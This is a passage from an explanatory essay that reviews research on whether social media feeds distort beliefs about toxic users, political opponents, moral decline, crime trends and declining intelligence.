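People guessed too high even compared with the most lenient count, which probably includes too many accounts. When Kumar and colleagues read comments by accounts that had never passed 0.9, they judged fewer than a third of the comments above the lower thresholds to be toxic. The true share of accounts that post toxic comments is therefore likely between 3% and 33%. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments*, which used software trained for the study and 16 years of data, found that about 13% of users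 had posted toxic comments. By that figure, people overestimated the share about threefold instead of thirteenfold.

Respondents understood what severe toxicity meant. In the second survey, they sorted 20 real comments, half of them severely toxic, and mostly agreed with the software. But they may not have realised how many unpleasant comments the software doesn't classify as severely toxic.

The Facebook figure comes from a much smaller sample. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) studied 1,191 people who had answered a survey during the 2016 US election and then given access to their Facebook profiles. Of these, 8.5% had shared at least one article from a list of fake-news sites. More than half of the Facebook users in the survey had not linked a profile, and people could delete embarrassing posts before giving access. The figure for ten or more articles depends on very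 few people, since only four had shared more than ten. The rate also varies with the setting. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, social media users in six African countries saw a false story about vaccines and infertility, and 13.8% shared it on Facebook.

### What people thought after hearing the real figure

The third survey was an experiment with 611 people. Half guessed the Reddit figure, then read two paragraphs giving the true figure and similar findings, with the message that "most people never share toxic online content". The other half read about how Reddit began.

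People who had read the correction felt more positive and saw less moral decline in their fellow Americans. The difference in perceived decline was 0.23 on the survey's scale, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that size. This is some of the only experimental evidence that beliefs about how many people behave badly affect beliefs about where society is heading, because none of the field experiments on feeds reported a measure of perceived decline.

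This evidence is fairly weak because the correction was good news and the history of Reddit used for comparison was not. Cheerful people may judge everything more kindly, including the nation's morals. Equally good news about something unrelated, such as a fall in cancer deaths, would have been a better comparison. The researchers also asked their questions straight away, so the effect may not have lasted until participants next opened an app.

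People in the survey wanted less harmful content online but underestimated how much the average American agreed with them. The correction also reduced this error. On Bluesky, users with the engagement-ranked feed probably made the opposite mistake and thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. People may underestimate how much the average citizen objects to such content while overestimating how much their own network does.

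The correction didn't change cynicism or general trust in people, contrary to what Lee and colleagues expected. People can apparently accept that few Reddit users are toxic without trusting strangers more.

### Who writes the posts

Few accounts are toxic partly because few people post much. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that social media distorts people's idea of what is normal because a small, extreme minority writes most of the posts. Van Bavel returned to the subject in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), which quotes a Facebook executive's 2020 claim that the site held a mirror up to society. People who make the distortion argument often cite four percentages, each from a different study.

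| Claim | Platform and period | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of users write 97% of political tweets | Twitter, 2018–19 | Tweets by US adults that mention national politics |
| 3% of accounts write 33% of content | Reddit, 2020–21 | All comments by accounts with at least one severely toxic comment |
| 0.1% of users share 80% of fake news | Twitter, late 2016 | Links to unreliable sites, shared by registered US voters |
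| 1% of communities start 74% of conflicts | Reddit, 2014–17 | Hostile links that sent members into another community |

The first figure is from the Pew Research Center. Pew also found that 39% of users had tweeted about national politics at least once in the year, and that such tweets made up only 13% of the total (Price 2019, *Data Analysis*). A few people wrote nearly all the political tweets.

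Active Reddit members who were usually civil wrote most of the abuse. When Kumar and colleagues sorted the toxic accounts they had enough data on, 71% were occasional offenders. These accounts wrote about 70% of the toxic comments, although only 2.4% of what a typical one posted was toxic. Serial offenders wrote 3%. The second figure therefore does not mean that a third of Reddit is toxic, or that a few trolls write most of the abuse. A screenshot of an occasional offender's toxic comment misrepresents its author as well as everyone else.

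Readers also see a sample of comments rather than a sample of people, so they never see users who don't comment. On Reddit, 3% of accounts have ever posted a severely toxic comment, but those accounts write 33% of all comments, toxic or not. A guess of 38% is therefore far too high for the share of accounts, but close to the share of comments that come from such accounts.

The fake-news figure comes from Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They followed 16,442 voters, so 0.1% is about 16 accounts. A typical one of these accounts tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the typical voter, and the researchers suspected that many of the 16 were partly automated. Only 1% of the voters accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news, so a small group can post most of a kind of content without most people seeing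 much of it.

The claim about conflicts is based on the number of communities, and one community can have many members. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) identified 1,809 cases in which a hostile post linked to another community and the post's readers went there to comment. Their example is a post in a conspiracy forum that invited readers to look at "all the brainwashed idiots" in a forum about documentaries. This is one of the few measures in the literature that comes close to counting posts that show others as foolish, although a link can be hostile without mocking anyone.

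Other surveys confirm that most users post little. Just before the 2020 election, 70% of American social media users told Pew that they never or rarely posted about political or social issues, according to AEI's *The Twitter electorate isn't the real electors*. On TikTok, the top 25% of adult users in the US produce 98% of the public videos, as Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) reports.

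The small group of people who write posts about politics can give readers a wrong picture of the public because they don't resemble everyone else. Törnberg (2026), using American election surveys, found that the most partisan people also post the most about politics, and that casual users are withdrawing. On X, the balance among people who post swung by more than 70 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. A regular reader could easily have mistaken that for a huge change in public opinion, when much of it may have been a change in who was still posting.

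Lisa Oswald and four colleagues call this the production-consumption gap. Their review, *The Tip of the Iceberg*, argues that the gap misleads researchers as well as users, since both treat what they can see as public opinion. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, Iyer (2025) describes one of their suggestions, showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. Readers would then see that, say, 400 angry shares came from 200,000 views. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* lists further ideas from Oswald's research that, like this one, don't require changing the ranking, such as rewarding first-time commenters and limiting how many comments one person can post.

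### Wrong about opponents, and about who is gullible

Surveys about politics find similar errors. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), the organisation More in Common asked Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with a series of statements, and what share of the other party they thought agreed. On average, people thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did. For example, Republicans guessed that about half of Democrats would disagree that most police are bad people, but 85% disagreed.

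In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood compared Americans' beliefs about who belongs to each party with the facts. Americans thought that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was about 6%) and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year (about 2%). People who were told the other party's true make-up saw its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. These findings resemble the result on moral decline, but concern a party instead of the whole country.

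Neither survey asked whether opponents were stupid. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi came closer in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), a study of about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more easily they thought it fooled others than themselves. They worried more about distant strangers than about friends and family.

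People can't all be harder to fool than average, but Altay and Acerbi didn't measure how gullible anyone was, so their surveys can't show how large the error is. Respondents who worried more were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation, so the belief that others are fools may help to spread posts that show them that way. Many of the people respondents worried about were strangers, whom they would mostly know through a screen.

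### People overestimate most small percentages

All these surveys ask for percentages, and people overestimate small percentages of almost anything. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2018 that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their estimate towards the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. In 2025 they and a colleague tested this on more than 100,000 estimates from 22 countries. People made the same errors about how many people have a passport or a washing machine as they did about the size of racial minorities, so these errors alone don't show that feeds distort beliefs about society.

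Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a share p:

log-odds of the answer = γ × log-odds of the true share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of a middling share

Here γ (gamma) is the weight a person gives to what they know. If γ is 1, they don't hedge, and if it is 0, they give the middling share for every question.

A 2022 YouGov poll allows a rough adjustment. On average, Americans guessed that 30% of adults live in New York City, when 3% do, and that 65% have finished high school, when 89% have. The formula fits both answers if γ is about 0.26 and the middling share is 52%. With those values, it predicts average guesses of 39% for Black Americans, who are 12% of adults, and 34% for Asian Americans, who are 6%. The average guesses in the poll were 41% and 29%, so errors of up to about five points in the formula's predictions are normal.

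The table applies the same formula to the surveys above.

| What people estimated | Measured share | Guess expected from hedging | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit accounts with a severely toxic comment | 3% | 30% | 41% |
| Facebook users who shared false news | 8.5% | 36% | 47% |
| Facebook users who shared ten or more false articles | under 0.5% | about 20% | 37% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 34% | 32% |
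| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2% | 28% | 38% |
| Opponents with extreme views | 30% | 46% | 55% |

Hedging accounts for most of the error in nearly every row. For Reddit, it explains about 27 of the 38 points. Roughly ten points usually remain, which is more than the normal miss but much less dramatic than a thirteenfold error. Ahler and Sood concluded that their results didn't come from trouble with numbers. The adjustment supports that conclusion for rich Republicans, but not for gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats, where hedging explains the whole error.

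For Reddit, even the last ten points depend on the threshold. If the true share is 14%, as the count at a threshold of 0.8 suggests, hedging alone would lead people to guess 40%, which is almost exactly what they said.

People also hedge more when they know less. Most Americans probably know more about New York than about the habits of Reddit users, so they might overestimate a figure about Reddit by ten points without thinking badly of anyone. To test this, researchers could ask about something harmless that 3% of accounts have done, such as posting a photograph of a loaf of bread. If people guessed 41% for that too, their answers about toxic comments would not show that they overestimate harmful behaviour in particular. Lee and colleagues mention the hedging explanation and call for more research comparing harmful behaviour with harmless behaviour.

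The answers can still be informative despite this objection. A person who hedges still reports that many Reddit users are toxic, and may act on that, for example by avoiding the site. But a guess of 41% may also mean little more than "I don't know", in which case it is weak evidence of how that person sees people.

### Whether heavy users are more wrong

If feeds cause these errors, people who use them more should make larger ones. In Lee and colleagues' first survey, accuracy was not significantly linked to time spent on Reddit or on social media in general. The survey had 295 participants, so it could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

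More in Common found that people who had posted about politics on social media overestimated the share of opponents with extreme views by 29 percentage points, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. The pattern isn't specific to social media, since people who followed the news most of the time were nearly three times as far off as those who followed it only now and then. Ahler and Sood likewise found larger errors among people with more interest in politics. In Brady's research on misread tweets, using social media to learn about politics was associated with overestimating outrage. Altay and Acerbi found only a weak and inconsistent link between disliking new technology and seeing misinformation as dangerous, but this concerns attitudes toward technology rather than use of it.

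Posting or scrolling may not have caused the 11-point gap between posters and non-posters. People who already think the other party is full of extremists have more reason to post about politics. Strong partisanship could also produce both the belief and the posting, since Törnberg found that the most partisan people post the most.

The lack of a link between hours of use and people's guesses in the Reddit survey doesn't rule out an effect of the feeds either. People who have never opened Reddit know it mainly from news reports, which tend to be about its worst moments. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that journalists and public intellectuals often exaggerate how much harmful content the average person sees. If light users get their impression from the news and heavy users get theirs from the site, both could guess 40% for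 different reasons. Hours of use are also a crude measure, because an hour a day in Reddit's gardening communities counts the same as an hour in its political ones, where users presumably read far more insults.

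## Evidence on how people judge social change

Judging how common foolishness is requires one fair sample of people, but judging whether it is spreading requires two, taken in the same way years apart. Hardly anyone keeps a record of their old feeds, so in practice people compare today's posts with what they remember of earlier ones.

In one respect, a trend is easier to judge correctly than a level. If a feed always exaggerates foolishness by the same factor, the error affects earlier and later samples alike and mostly cancels out, just as a scale that reads 5% too high still shows whether someone has gained weight. The error doesn't cancel out if the filter changes. Suppose absurd posts fell from 2% of everything people write to 1%, while a newest-first feed gave way to one that favours absurd posts by a factor of five. Their share of the feed would rise from 2% to about 4.8% (0.05 out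 of 1.04). Even a user who kept perfect records would see foolishness more than double while it actually halved. A growing pool of posts would also make the worst ones look worse.

Memory adds errors of its own, and psychologists have found people misjudging social change in surveys that long predate ranked feeds.

### Seventy years of reported moral decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, searched pollsters' archives for questions about whether people were becoming more or less moral. They found 177 that representative samples of Americans had answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, most people said that morality had declined. The year of the survey made no significant difference. In 59 other countries, most people reported decline on 86% of 58 questions.

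Many respondents saw progress in how some groups are treated. In the American surveys, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about gay people and people with physical disabilities. In a separate study, paying people for accurate answers didn't remove the belief in decline.

The archives mostly record whether people saw a decline, not how large they thought it was. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore asked new samples to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. In 2020, 698 Americans gave average ratings of 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010, and 4.39 for people in 2020. The perceived fall was more than twice as large in the second decade, when ranked feeds spread, as in the first. This would be expected if the feeds lowered people's opinion of others, but 2020 was also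 the first year of the pandemic. Participants in a smaller sample, asked about every second year from 2010, gave ratings that fell fairly steadily, with the largest drop at the end.

Older people reported more total decline than younger people, but only because they were looking back over more years. Both groups reported the same decline per year. Young adults generally use social media more, so this is some evidence against a large effect of feeds.

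To check whether people had become less decent, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 survey questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020. Pollsters asked, for example, whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If people had become much less decent, the answers should have got worse, but on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

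Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite an analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation in these games rose between 1956 and 2017, but most people they asked thought it had fallen.

### Biased exposure and biased memory

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce the illusion. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the mass media report plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or soften faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

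Suppose 9% of the posts in a user's feed are absurd, both now and ten years ago, and the user has forgotten half of the old absurd posts but none of the other old posts. The remembered share is 4.5 out of 95.5, or about 4.7%, so absurdity seems to have nearly doubled. If only 2% of the posts were absurd in both periods, the same forgetting would make the share seem to have risen from about 1% to 2%. A feed with more absurd posts therefore produces a larger apparent rise in percentage points, but the share seems to roughly double in both cases.

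This explanation does not fit easily with the availability heuristic, which would require people to recall absurd posts more easily than dull ones. Both could be true at different times if people easily recall a striking post the next day, but it no longer bothers them ten years later. However, much of the research on fading memories is about events in people's own lives, and memories of a stranger's silly opinion may fade differently.

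If hearing bad things about people contributes to the belief that morality is declining, people should see less decline among those they mostly hear good things about. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 Americans about people who were adults in both 2005 and 2020. Participants thought these people had become less moral in general, by 0.15 points, but that the ones they knew personally had become more moral, by 0.23 points. Seeing strangers in a feed or on television could produce this gap, so the result is not evidence about feeds in particular.

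People should also see less decline in years they can't remember. Another 387 Americans rated people at five points in time.

| Period rated | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| 20 years after birth | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert say these results make their explanation plausible but don't show that the mechanism they propose causes the illusion. People have many other reasons to think well of their friends.

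### Whether the decline is really an illusion

Scott Alexander, who made the argument about cardiologists described earlier, objects in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a time for anyone to notice a change. The only series he found from the 1960s is about whether people are afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. The share who are afraid rose only from 34% to 37%, although by his figures violent crime became about 2.5 times as common. Many people moved to safer suburbs in that time, so the share could stay nearly the same even though crime rose.

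Alexander also points to a question about whether other people can be trusted. The share who say yes has fallen from about 45% to 30% over 50 years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert class the change as negligible. He suspects that "variance explained" makes large changes sound small, and the arithmetic supports him. If the share saying yes changes steadily by d, and researchers ask equally often throughout the period, the year explains roughly

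(d² / 12) / (p(1 − p))

of the variation, where p is the average share. With d at 0.15 and p at 0.375, the result is 0.8%, which matches the figure for the trust question. Most of the variation is between people answering in the same year, so even a 15-point fall explains very little of it. By the same formula, an average of 0.3% is compatible with changes of about nine points in either direction.

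The surveys are therefore better evidence against a steep decline than against a slow one. However, the trust question is a weak counterexample because it measures what people believe about strangers, and falling trust could be part of the illusion.

Alexander offers another explanation, that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. Someone born in 1940 and taught to value churchgoing and chastity before marriage has seen both become less common. That person would be right about the change, but younger people might not regard it as a decline. This could also explain why ratings peak around the year of birth.

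Alexander's explanation works less well for the ratings of how kind and honest people are, since most generations value both. He is more sympathetic to Mastroianni and Gilbert's claims about these qualities. He cites the slightly lower rating for 40 years before birth as support for his explanation, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Changes in opinion

People seem to do better when they judge changes in public opinion. In *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Adam Mastroianni describes a 2022 study he did with Jason Dana. They showed 943 Americans some of 51 polling questions, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and gun control, and asked them to estimate how people had answered each one in an early year and a recent year.

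The average estimate of the change was too large on 57% of the questions and too small on 20%. On another 20%, participants got the direction wrong. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen. They usually overestimated how far opinion had moved in a liberal direction, as if they imagined the past as more conservative than it was.

Hedging explained much of the error in the surveys of toxic users, but it can't explain why people overestimated change. Shifting both estimates towards the middle brings them closer together, so hedging should make people underestimate change.

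*The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) reanalysed these data together with two other studies, covering 2,236 people in total. The correlation between perceived and actual change was about 0.7 in each study. Among people who thought an opinion had changed, 70% got the direction right. Almost everyone could tell to some extent which opinions had changed a lot and which only a little.

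The two analyses are compatible, because a person can know that support for gay marriage has risen much more than support for most other causes and still be far off on the percentages. Mastroianni and Dana also count people who saw no change, when there had been some, as wrong about its direction, which slightly overstates people's confusion.

Changes in public opinion may be easier to judge than changes in everyday conduct because laws and court decisions give people clues, though the clues can mislead. Mastroianni describes research by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck on the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. After the ruling, Americans thought that other people's support for same-sex marriage had increased, although it hadn't changed. Small increases in rudeness or silliness don't lead to laws or court decisions, so a user who wants to judge that trend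 has to rely on examples.

Telling people the true trend may not help. In pilot studies, Mastroianni and Dana showed participants the real polling figures, but this had no effect, mainly because participants didn't believe the figures.

### Judging the young

Complaints about the young are a common way of saying that people are getting worse. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked American adults to compare today's children with the children of their own youth. On average, adults thought children had become less respectful of their elders and enjoyed reading less. They didn't think children had become less intelligent, the judgement closest to foolishness, but only 134 people answered that question.

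Adults who scored high on any of the three traits saw more decline in that trait among children. People who did well on a vocabulary test were more likely to think children were getting less intelligent, and well-read people were more likely to think children had stopped enjoying books. Well-read people who enjoy reading now seem to remember enjoying it more as children, and to assume that their friends did too. People who are proud of their good sense may likewise remember the past as more sensible than it was.

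To test the role of memory, Protzko and Schooler randomly told 1,500 people that they were either very well read or very poorly read. People who heard that they were poorly read remembered enjoying books less as children, which led them to see less decline in children today. The effect was tiny, so most of the belief in a decline must come from something else.

The belief might also be partly true. Protzko and Schooler say they can't rule out a real decline, and reading for fun has declined. In the US government's national assessment, the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023. But people seem to notice improvements less readily. A follow-up, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, found no trait that adults, on average, thought was improving in young people, even though one of the traits, the ability to wait for a reward, has improved over generations.

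### When the meaning of the word changes

A person can also misjudge a trend because their idea of what counts has changed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students then started to call purplish shades blue that they had earlier called "not blue".

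Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, nor did paying them to be consistent. The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rarer, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues found that when blue dots became rarer, people called more of the borderline ones blue. This result is often used to explain why people overlook progress. If people were becoming less foolish, for example, observers might start to count milder remarks as foolish and miss the improvement. The experiment also found the reverse: when blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline ones blue. By analogy, a feed that fills up with egregious posts should make ordinary silliness look more acceptable,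 which would hide part of the apparent rise in foolishness.

Even the basic effect depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, such as looking for a target in a picture, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. Judging posts in a feed resembles both visual search and the tasks that produced the basic effect, so it is hard to say which result would apply.

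### Online toxicity since the 1990s

The internet provides a long record of how people treat each other. Michele Avalle and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest came from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, and the newest from sites such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They scored the comments for toxicity with Perspective, the Google tool used in the Reddit study.

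A study of online conversations found similar patterns across platforms and decades. Longer conversations tended to be more toxic, but toxicity didn't reliably drive people away, and most comments weren't toxic. Usenet had no engagement ranking, so toxicity evidently doesn't depend on it. People who think online conversation used to be civil are probably remembering a friendlier part of the internet, or remembering it as friendlier than it was.

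The comparison is limited because software built in the 2010s may misclassify insults from 1995, and because Usenet's users then were a small and unusual group. More importantly, Avalle and colleagues counted what people wrote, so their data can't be used to tell whether ranking has put toxic comments in front of more readers.

### Crime in the United States

Crime is one of the few areas with both official counts and a long series of polls on what people think the trend is, though it has little to do with foolishness. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. The highest share to say there was more was 89%, in 1992, according to Gallup's *Record-High 56% in U.S. Perceive Local Crime Has Increased* (2022). The violent crime rate fell by about half between the early 1990s and 2024, by the FBI's figures. Yet at least half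 of Americans said crime was rising in every Gallup poll from 2002, two years before Facebook existed, to 2024.

Americans' views of crime look more accurate in the latest poll. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that the share who think crime has risen dropped to 46% in November 2026, the lowest since 2001. Every type of violent and property crime fell in 2025, as did crime that victims didn't report to the police. R Street Institute's *The Perception Paradox* (2026) also describes public fear of crime as beginning to ease.

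Most of the change came from Republicans and Democrats switching positions. Between 2024 and 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office, the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90% to 35%. Among Democrats it rose from 29% to 45%, although crime was falling. If people had simply noticed the fall in crime, both shares should have gone down. Both 2026 figures are below the national figure of 46%, so independents must have been more likely than members of either party to think crime was rising.

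In 27 of the 32 years Gallup has surveyed, people in the president's party were less likely to say that crime was rising, by Asher's count. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the same reversals under George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden. A Republican's answer may partly express dislike of the president, in which case neither feeds nor memory would be the main cause. Events also affect people's answers. Gallup found that views of both national and local crime worsened after murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020.

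People are also less gloomy about places they know. In 2025, 30% of respondents told Gallup that crime had risen in their own area, while nearly half said it had risen nationally. This resembles Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding that people see improvement in their friends and decline in everyone else. The gap between local and national answers fits the idea that second-hand examples make the world look worse, but it is far older than ranked feeds.

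Beliefs about distant cities may have changed more recently. Saad (2026), in *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety*, reports that more Americans now consider those two cities safe than at any time since 1990, while the shares who consider Minneapolis and Seattle safe are at record lows. Asher notes that five of the six cities Americans consider least safe are on track for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. Republicans and Democrats now disagree widely about which cities are safe, but mostly didn't 20 years ago.

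That disagreement grew over roughly the period in which ranked feeds spread, so it is more plausibly an effect of feeds than the belief that crime is rising. Partisan television and politicians' speeches about particular cities may also have contributed. Asking people about safety is also slightly different from asking them about the crime trend. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Perception and Reality* distinguishes beliefs about whether crime is rising from fear, which has more to do with feeling personally vulnerable.

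### Are people becoming more foolish?

A person who feels that people have become more foolish could be right, or could be wrong for several reasons. The table lists the main possibilities and the kind of evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | More foolish people? | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeds select more foolish posts than they used to | No | Foolish posts become more common in feeds but not among all posts |
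| More people publish their thoughts, and faster | No | People who now post were just as foolish in private before |
| People have forgotten the foolishness of the past | No | Old letters and forum archives turn out to be as silly as today's posts |
| The observer has become wiser or harder to please | No | The same person judges an old post more harshly than they once did |
| Foolishness now attracts attention and money | In behaviour, not ability | Foolish posts become rarer when the rewards stop |
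| Something has damaged people's reasoning | Yes | Scores on the same tests fall among comparable people |

Several of these could be true together. In 1970, a man with an absurd theory about the moon might have told six people in a bar. Today he can post it, and a ranking model may show it to thousands of people who want to argue with him. A performer may then notice how well the post did and make a video in the same style. All of this could happen without any change in the number of people who believe absurd things about the moon.

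Foolishness can also become easier to notice without becoming more common. If nearly everyone in a town shares a mistaken belief, few people there will find it foolish. When people get their beliefs from many different places, they find each other's errors ridiculous, even if the average number of errors is the same. Some of the foolish comments may also come from bots, and readers who can't tell will blame the public for them.

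People who think the decline is real have blamed schools, medicines, diet, carbon dioxide, lead and social media. Lead is an unlikely cause of a recent decline in the United States, because childhood exposure was highest for people born around 1970 and has fallen a great deal since. That exposure could still affect how that generation behaves now. An ageing population could also lower average scores on some tests, even if no generation is less able than the last.

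#### What the tests show

Some test scores have fallen. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 on practical reading and mathematics. In the United States, the average literacy score fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023, and the share of adults at the lowest levels rose from 19% to 28%. Numeracy fell too. Among the countries that took part in both main rounds, about a decade apart, only Finland and Denmark clearly improved in literacy.

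Intelligence test scores rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Protzko and Schooler wrote in 2019 that scores were still rising in the United States but had stalled or reversed in some other countries. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analyzed the scores of nearly 400,000 Americans who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning and completing patterns fell, while scores for rotating shapes in the mind rose. The participants chose to take the test, so the kind of person who took it may have changed over those years.

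Norway has better data because nearly all young men there took the same test for military service. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The fall also appeared between older and younger brothers in the same families, so it can't come only from immigration or from differences in which families had more children. Feeds can't have started the decline, because many of these men took the test before social media existed.

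Tests have therefore not disproved the impression that people are becoming more foolish. The share of American adults with very low literacy rose by nearly half in six years. This is proportionally similar to the effect found in the 2023 audit, where Twitter's ranking favoured hostile tweets by a factor of 1.4. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a real social change is not necessarily small compared with the effect of a feed.

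People with low literacy can still have excellent judgement, and many absurd opinions online are well written. The tests in these studies don't measure how often people hold confident, silly opinions or behave badly in public. Probably, some skills have declined in some countries, and the apparent increase in foolish people comes at least partly from who posts, what feeds select and what observers remember. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

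### A belief older than ranked feeds

People complained about social decline long before ranked feeds existed, which is the most serious problem for the proposed link between these feeds and beliefs about social change. The Roman historian Livy did so more than 2,000 years ago. A London minister, Thomas Barnes, complained in 1624 that young people had never been "more sawcie". Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, cite Socrates, who worried that writing would make learners forgetful. The surveys of 59 countries that Mastroianni and Gilbert used all date from 1996 to 2007, before most respondents had seen any social media feed.

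Ranked feeds are therefore not necessary for people to believe in decline, but they could still strengthen that belief. If they do, the belief should have grown since about 2010, but Mastroianni and Gilbert found no growth between 1949 and 2019.

But their test would be poor at detecting a late change, because it fitted a single straight line to 70 years of surveys. If the share of people who saw decline had been flat until 2010 and then jumped by ten percentage points, the slope of the line would rise by only about 0.1 points a year, assuming the surveys were spread evenly over the years. The reported estimate was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.24, so the test could easily miss a jump of that size, though probably not a very large one.

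The surveys also counted how many people saw a decline, and in most of them a majority already did. Feeds might instead make the decline seem steeper to people who already believed in it. Testing this would require ratings of past and present people from both before and after ranked feeds. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected theirs in 2020 and 2021, so there are no earlier ratings to compare them with.

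No study found so far isolates the effect of an engagement-ranked feed on beliefs about whether people are getting better or worse. Vartanova and colleagues say they can't tell where people got their impressions of changing opinion. Mastroianni and Gilbert blame biased exposure in general and didn't measure anyone's feed. The nearest experimental evidence is the correction about toxic Reddit users, which reduced belief in moral decline but did so by giving people information, without changing their feeds.

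Researchers could test this by adding a few questions to the trials that already switch ranking on and off. After some weeks with a ranked or a chronological feed, participants would rate how honest, kind and sensible people are today and how they were ten years ago. If ranking makes people think worse of the present alone, only the rating for today should fall, and the perceived decline would grow. If it makes them think worse of people in general, both ratings should fall by about the same amount, and the perceived decline would not change much.
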